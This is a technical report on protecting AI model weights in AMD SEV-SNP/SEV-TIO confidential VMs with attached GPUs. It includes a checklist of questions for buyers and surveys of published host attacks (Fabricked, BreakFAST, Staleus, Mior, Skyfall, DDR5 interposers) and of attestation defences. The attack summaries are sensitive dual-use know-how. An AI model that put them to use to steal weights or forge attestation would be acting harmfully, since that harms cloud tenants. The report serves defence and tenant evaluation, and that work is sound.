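Google more likely uses TDISP than a private scheme. The EPYC 9005 supports Trusted I/O and the TPU 8t has a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 interface, so the hardware is consistent with TDISP. In AMD's published firmware interface, the ASP allows access to private memory only for devices that it has connected and bound through TDISP. A private scheme would therefore need either different firmware from AMD or a bounce buffer, which would contradict the description of direct access. But Google is a large enough customer to get special firmware, so its use of TDISP remains an inference.

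Customers cannot use the TPU 8tx yet. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* page lists it as "Coming soon", and Google had not announced specifications, prices or shipping dates by 12 November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reworks TPU silicon into specialized systems for agents and security*. At the time of the announcement, Google's documentation still said that customers could not attach TPUs to Confidential VMs.

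If the TPU 8tx does use TDISP, that will be strong evidence that the host side of SEV-TIO works in production on the EPYC 9005, but not that an Instinct GPU supports the device side. Google also controls its own host software, so its success would not mean that a customer could build the same system with a standard Linux kernel.

### Questions for a seller

A buyer should check the host processor first, because SEV-TIO is impossible on Intel processors and the EPYC 9004 series. If the host has an EPYC 9005 but the seller cannot show that the GPU was assigned to the VM through TDISP, the buyer should assume that the operator can read the weights and prompts.

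According to *AMD SEV-SNP: A Confidential Computing Primer* (2026), the guest report shows whether Trusted I/O is present, and the platform, the device and the guest must all support it. A positive entry therefore proves that the platform has Trusted I/O, but not that the guest has admitted a particular GPU.

It is harder to find out whether data still passes through a bounce buffer. Linux can log each use of its general bounce buffer, but an empty log does not prove that the path is direct. Asad and Grunseid saw no entries for NVIDIA's GPU, although its driver was using its own bounce buffers. High transfer speed does not prove it either, since an ordinary unprotected GPU is also fast. The buyer needs both the log and the evidence that the ASP opened private memory to the GPU.

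A speed test should use the buyer's own model and increase the load until throughput stops rising. In the H100 tests by Wang and colleagues, throughput for Qwen3-30B-A3B stopped rising at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode but kept rising up to 40 with that mode off, a difference that would not have appeared at low load.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which processor does the host have? | An exact model number, and a guest report with AMD certificates for that processor generation |
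| Does the VM use SEV-SNP or an older form of SEV? | A guest report that includes a nonce from the buyer and passes the buyer's own checks |
| Is Trusted I/O on? | The entry for it in the guest report |
| Did the VM admit this GPU through TDISP? | A log that names the GPU model and shows the connect, lock and accept steps, with the interface report and the ASP's digests |
| Can the buyer check that the GPU is genuine? | AMD's root certificate, reference measurements and revocation list for that Instinct model |
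| Does data still pass through shared memory? | A record of the SDTE write succeeding, and a bounce-buffer log from a full model load |
| What protects traffic between GPUs? | The algorithm, the holder of the keys, and a method for the guest to check that encryption is on |
| Who supports the whole combination? | A written statement that names the server, BIOS, SEV firmware, GPU firmware, kernel and ROCm version |
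| What happens to the data when the rental ends? | The provider's reset procedure, including the case where the GPU has stopped responding |
| How much speed does the protection cost? | Two runs of the buyer's model on the same machine, with protection on and off |

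## Attacks on the host that would expose the GPU too

A guest that admits a GPU through SEV-TIO depends on the processor for nearly all its information about that GPU. The ASP maintains the session with the GPU, gives the guest the digests of the device evidence, sets the keys for the PCIe link and writes the SDTE. The RMP determines which pages the GPU may access. An attacker who can corrupt the RMP or feed the ASP false information can therefore steal a model's weights even if the GPU and its firmware are sound.

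### How an honest GPU's data would leak

Suppose a tenant's key server releases the weights only after checking the guest report and the GPU evidence. An operator who has broken SEV-SNP could still get the weights in these ways:

- **Debugging.** If the operator reverses the guest's ban on debugging after the check, the ASP's own debug commands will decrypt private pages for the hypervisor, including weights on their way to the GPU.
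- **A false guest report.** The operator starts a VM with its own software and has the ASP sign a report that describes the tenant's software. The server then sends the key to the wrong VM. The GPU evidence does not help, because the server relies on the VM's software to compare the digests.
- **A second device.** With the IOMMU's checks disabled, any other device in the server can read the pages that the guest opened only to its GPU.

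The GPU would not detect any of this. Under TDISP, it monitors its own settings, which do not change, so the TDI stays in the Run state.

### The fabric inside the processor

An EPYC processor consists of several dies connected by Infinity Fabric. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* explains that one part of this fabric carries memory reads and writes, and another carries the settings of components such as the memory controllers and the IOMMU. On an ordinary server, the BIOS configures the routes and the other components trust them. SEV-SNP treats the BIOS and the hypervisor as hostile, but they can still change some of these settings. The ASP's reads and writes cross the same fabric.

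*RMPocalypse* (2025) corrupted the RMP while the ASP was building it. AMD attributed this to a race condition, according to server maker MiTAC Computing's security page. Four attacks published in 2026 interfere with the ASP's access to memory instead.

*Fabricked* (2026) exploits the ASP's reliance on the BIOS to lock the routing settings. The attacker leaves them unlocked and changes the routes so that the ASP's writes to the RMP never arrive. The host can then read and write guest memory and forge guest reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10, but that score counts only damage to integrity and no loss of confidentiality, so it understates the risk to a tenant with secret weights.

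**BreakFAST** (Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) exploited the high privileges that the ASP attaches even to ordinary memory accesses that do not need them. It redirected some of these accesses to configuration registers, which gave the hypervisor control of settings that only the ASP may change. The attack used this control to forge guest reports, enable debugging on a VM that prohibited it, and disable the IOMMU's protection of guest memory. Any device capable of DMA could then reach that memory.

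***Staleus*** (Schlüter and Shinde, 2026) found that the hypervisor could turn off the hardware mechanism that normally keeps the ASP's view of memory consistent with the processor's caches. The ASP then read old data, and a cache could later overwrite what the ASP had written. Schlüter and Shinde used this to forge the page where the ASP keeps a guest's policy and report data, and gained full read and write access to a VM that had passed attestation.

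**Mior.** The ASP checked that data had reached memory by reading back what it had written. *Mior* (2026) redirected these accesses to a graphics card under the researchers' control. The card could return the expected values, so the startup checks passed while part of the real RMP remained uninitialised, including the entry that protects the table itself (The Hacker News, *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets*, 2026). The researchers could then enable debugging on a VM that prohibited it, and did so in all 1,000 attempts. In a second test, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, whose reports then described the harmless software.

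| Attack | Access the attacker needs | Tested processors | AMD's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricked | BIOS and hypervisor | Zen 5 | Firmware fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005, released in November and December 2025 |
| BreakFAST | Hypervisor | EPYC 9334 and 9135 | Two CVE numbers and a bulletin in May 2026 |
| Staleus | Hypervisor | EPYC 9124 and 9135 | CVE-2025-54509 and a bulletin |
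| Mior | BIOS, hypervisor and a PCIe device | EPYC 9135 | SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026; platform firmware planned for December |

None of these attacks requires opening the server. The EPYC 9135 belongs to the 9005 series, so the attacks worked on the first generation to have Trusted I/O.

AMD accepted that BreakFAST and Staleus fall within SEV-SNP's threat model. AMD's account of Staleus, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, describes a threat to guest integrity, although the researchers could also read the guest's memory. AMD's May bulletin attributes one of the two BreakFAST flaws to missing locks on routing registers, which is similar to the cause of Fabricked. Mior is a separate flaw that the Fabricked fix does not address. The Mior team believes that Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors may also be vulnerable but has not tested them.

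The researchers argue in their overview that nobody can exhaustively test the fabric's configuration, because it spans dozens of components whose settings depend on one another. Four successful attacks in one year support this view, and tenants should expect more.

### Whether admitting a GPU changes the exposure

No one appears to have published an attack on a TDISP device attached to an AMD host. The fabric attacks target the processor, so they do not require an attack on the device.

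Fabricked and Staleus work the same way whether or not the guest has a GPU. Admitting a GPU only increases what the attacker can gain, because the guest then exchanges weights, prompts and answers with it through private memory.

Mior needs a PCIe device that the host controls, and a GPU server has several. TDISP does not prevent the attack, because the ASP initialises the RMP before it connects to any GPU, while the host still controls every card in the server.

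BreakFAST is the attack most relevant to device assignment. Until a guest authenticates a GPU, the IOMMU keeps that GPU out of private memory, and BreakFAST can disable this protection. A counterfeit GPU could then read the guest's memory without passing any check. An attacker with this much control might also be able to change an SDTE or the link keys in the root port, but BreakFAST reports no attempt at either.

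*CVE-2025-29946* (2026) reports that SEV firmware on the EPYC 9005 does not fully flush the IOMMU, which may compromise guest memory. If the leftover data includes cached permissions or translations, a GPU could keep access that the guest or host had withdrawn, which would make the flaw more serious for a guest with an admitted device. The record associates the flaw with version 1.0.0.6 of TurinPI, the AMD Platform Initialization firmware package that server makers build into their BIOS. It does not make clear whether that version is affected or fixed.

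### Secrets that leak from processor cores

An operator can also get the weights by stealing the key that decrypts them. *SKYFALL*, published in November 2026 by researchers at ETH Zurich and Google, shows that a hypervisor can recover a VM's saved register values from data left in a core's cache after the VM fails to start. In one test, the team recovered a disk encryption key after changing the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers. The team says that in a real attack, the hypervisor could instead step through the VM's execution to reach the same moment.

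A guest that decrypts its model on the processor could expose the key this way. The operator could then decrypt its own copy of the stored weights without involving the GPU. AMD lists microcode to mitigate Skyfall, also dated 12 August, and planned to give server makers the corresponding platform firmware in November.

*StackWarp* (Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues) describes an attack that corrupts a guest's stack pointer, the register that tracks where a program keeps its temporary data. It works on hosts that enable simultaneous multithreading, which lets two threads share a core. If the guest has a GPU, the host might use the attack to make the driver or the attestation software skip a check.

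The hypervisor can also learn about guest data from its ciphertext, because SEV-SNP always produces the same ciphertext for the same data at the same address. *Heracles* (2025) exploits this by having the hardware move and re-encrypt guest pages, so that the hypervisor can compare the results with known data. Ciphertext hiding, an optional SEV-SNP feature, prevents the hypervisor from reading encrypted guest memory, but it did not stop Mior, which used the ASP's debug commands to get plaintext.

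In *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels*, AMD says that attacks using cache and memory bandwidth controls are outside its threat model. For PowerHooK, which extracts key bytes from power readings, AMD points to a supported configuration that addresses access to the power meter. Admitting a GPU does not affect either attack.

### Probes on the memory bus

A physical attacker can place an interposer, a small circuit board, between a memory module and its socket. Researchers have built several:

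| Attack | What the interposer does | Cost | Memory | Result on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM (2025) | Redirects memory addresses while the server runs | $50 | DDR4 | Corrupts or replays an SEV-SNP guest's encrypted memory |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Records memory traffic | Described as cheap, with off-the-shelf parts | DDR5 | Extracts cryptographic keys, even with ciphertext hiding |
| DDRop (2026) | Makes selected writes disappear | $159 in parts | DDR5 | Makes a guest use old data |

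The Hacker News (2025) reported that Battering RAM behaves normally at startup, so it passes AMD's checks for two addresses that map to the same memory. But it works only on DDR4 systems, and the EPYC 9005 uses DDR5, so the relevant attacks for SEV-TIO are those on DDR5.

*TEE.fail* has the most direct implications for GPUs. Besides extracting keys from VMs, it showed that attestation keys stolen from the processor, rather than the GPU, can defeat NVIDIA's confidential GPU system and let an attacker run AI jobs without any protection. A server that relied on SEV-TIO would have the same problem if an attacker extracted the key that signs AMD guest reports, because the attacker could then invent both the VM and the digests of its GPU.

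*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) presents an interposer designed to work at full DDR5 speed. An attacker can install it in minutes and then needs only software. *DDRop* describes forging attestation reports on Intel TDX, but not on AMD.

AMD does not plan to fix the flaw behind TEE.fail. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) explains that physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP, as AMD also said in its earlier notice on memory aliasing.

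This position is consistent with AMD's published threat model but does not suit every tenant. An operator's employees can open its servers, and De Meulemeester and colleagues also mention tampering during delivery and access compelled by the authorities. A tenant who distrusts the operator's staff as well as its software needs protection that AMD does not promise with SEV-SNP.

### Why IDE does not protect memory

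IDE ends at the root port, so it does not protect against an interposer at a memory module. Only the guest's memory encryption protects the data there.

Memory encryption provides weaker protection than IDE, which is designed to detect altered or repeated packets, although the standard has the flaws described earlier. Memory encryption has no such check, so the processor cannot detect when the ciphertext it reads is out of date.

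Suppose a GPU finishes an answer and writes it to the guest's private memory:

1. The GPU sends the answer over the encrypted link. The root port checks the tag and accepts the packet.
2. The IOMMU finds that the GPU may write to the page.
3. The memory controller encrypts the answer and sends it to the module.
4. The interposer makes the module discard the write.
5. The guest reads the page and gets the previous answer, which decrypts normally.

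The GPU, the link and the RMP have all worked correctly, but the guest has the wrong result.

An interposer that only records traffic could look for patterns in the answers. If the GPU writes each output token to the same place and the surrounding data stays the same, equal tokens produce equal ciphertext. This is an inference from how the encryption works, and no one appears to have demonstrated it with an Instinct GPU.

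One advantage of admitting a GPU is that an interposer on the server's memory modules cannot reach weights held in the GPU's high-bandwidth memory. A careful guest could therefore overwrite its copy in server memory after loading the model, but prompts, answers and encryption keys would still pass through there.

### Countermeasures in the EPYC 9006

In its overview of the SEV technologies, AMD names several new security features for the EPYC 9006. It gives little more than their names, so the purposes below are partly inferences:

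| Feature | Likely purpose |
|---|---|
| Enhanced ASP root of trust | Make it harder to run unauthorised firmware on the ASP or steal its secrets |
| Integrated Caliptra | Add an open design for a hardware root of trust, which authenticates and measures firmware at startup |
| Post-quantum cryptography, LMS only | Protect firmware signatures from forgery by a quantum computer |
| Physical and side-channel attack mitigations | Not specified |

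A fifth item, Reverse Map Table Optimizations, seems to be about speed rather than security.

In the most important entry, AMD does not name the physical attacks it has in mind, so the mitigations might address voltage glitches or power measurements rather than memory interposers. Stopping DDRop would require a way to detect stale memory, which AMD does not mention. The entry does suggest that AMD now considers some physical attacks worth resisting, even though it excludes them from SEV-SNP's threat model.

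None of the entries mentions Infinity Fabric's configuration either. A better root of trust can stop someone from replacing the ASP's firmware, but the fabric attacks tricked genuine firmware. A buyer should ask AMD whether the EPYC 9006 has hardware changes to block these attacks or relies on the same kind of firmware checks as the 9005.

### Minimum versions in the guest report

A fix protects a tenant only if the tenant can tell that the host has installed it. The guest report includes a TCB version, which combines security version numbers for the ASP's bootloader, the SEV firmware and the processor's microcode.

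The key that signs the report depends on these numbers, and Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe how the EPYC 7003 derives it. Each chip has a secret root seed, and the hardware applies a one-way hash function H to it repeatedly:

s₂₅₅ = root seed, and sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware version 28 receives a secret derived from s₂₈. It would need s₂₉ to sign as version 29, but it cannot reverse the hash to get it. AMD deliberately lets newer firmware calculate the older secrets.

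In its Fabricked bulletin, AMD lists the SEV firmware versions that a verifier should require:

| EPYC series | Platform firmware | Minimum TCB[SNP] | Release date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7003 | MilanPI 1.0.0.J | 0x1D, plus a mitigation bit | 2 December 2025 |
| 8004 and 9004 | GenoaPI 1.0.0.H | 0x1C | 15 December 2025 |
| 9005 | TurinPI 1.0.0.8 | 0x5 | 26 November 2025 |

These values are only a starting point because they predate the fix for Mior. The key server should use the highest value from all of AMD's current bulletins and set a separate minimum for microcode. For StackWarp on the EPYC 9005, AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists microcode minimums of 0x51 and 0x4E, apparently for two variants of the chip.

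This check should also work against hosts that use the fabric attacks to forge reports. The researchers changed the information about a VM in a report, but they do not describe stealing the key for a newer firmware version. A report from an unpatched host should therefore still show the old version.

The attestation report includes indicators for some fixes. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that lets an attacker with physical access run code on the ASP. Supermicro's *AMD Security Bulletin AMD-SB-3033, August 2026* (2026) explains that rolling back to firmware from before a 2024 patch could expose the flaw again. AMD considers the attack out of scope but provided mitigations, and it tells verifiers to check bit 5 of the report's platform information.

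An operator can install fixes through a BIOS update, or can load SEV firmware and microcode fixes while the server is running. For Mior, the operator should also restart SEV-SNP and rebuild the RMP, because the attack takes effect at startup. The platform firmware for Mior was not due until December 2026, so many hosts may not have it yet. A tenant with valuable weights should wait for a host that meets the new minimum rather than lower the requirement.

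### Revocation and physical access

Version checks fail if an attacker has the root seed. Shen and Qin extracted it from an EPYC 7413 using software alone. They first ran their own code on the ASP, then exploited missing write protection on the chip's fuses. With the seed, they could sign a report for any firmware version, including versions that fix the flaws they used, so new firmware cannot restore trust in a chip whose seed has leaked.

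The researchers demonstrated this only on the EPYC 7003 series, which does not support SEV-TIO. A key server that trusts every EPYC generation could still accept a forged report from one of these chips. AMD publishes separate root certificates for each generation, so the server can avoid this by accepting only those for the expected processors.

If a key leaks from a newer chip, the server has to rely on AMD's revocation list. It should download the list regularly and refuse to release weights if its copy is too old. But revocation helps only after someone has reported the theft. A tenant can reduce this risk by requiring reports signed with the chip-specific VCEK and accepting only chips on an agreed list, which would make keys stolen from a server elsewhere useless.

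The remaining defence against interposers is physical security. An operator should inspect memory sockets when a server arrives and after every repair, record who opens the chassis, and require a second person to be present. A tenant cannot verify these measures through attestation and would need an independent audit, or a locked cage with its own servers. The precautions should cover the whole server, because an attacker who cannot break into the GPU can still attack the processor's memory.
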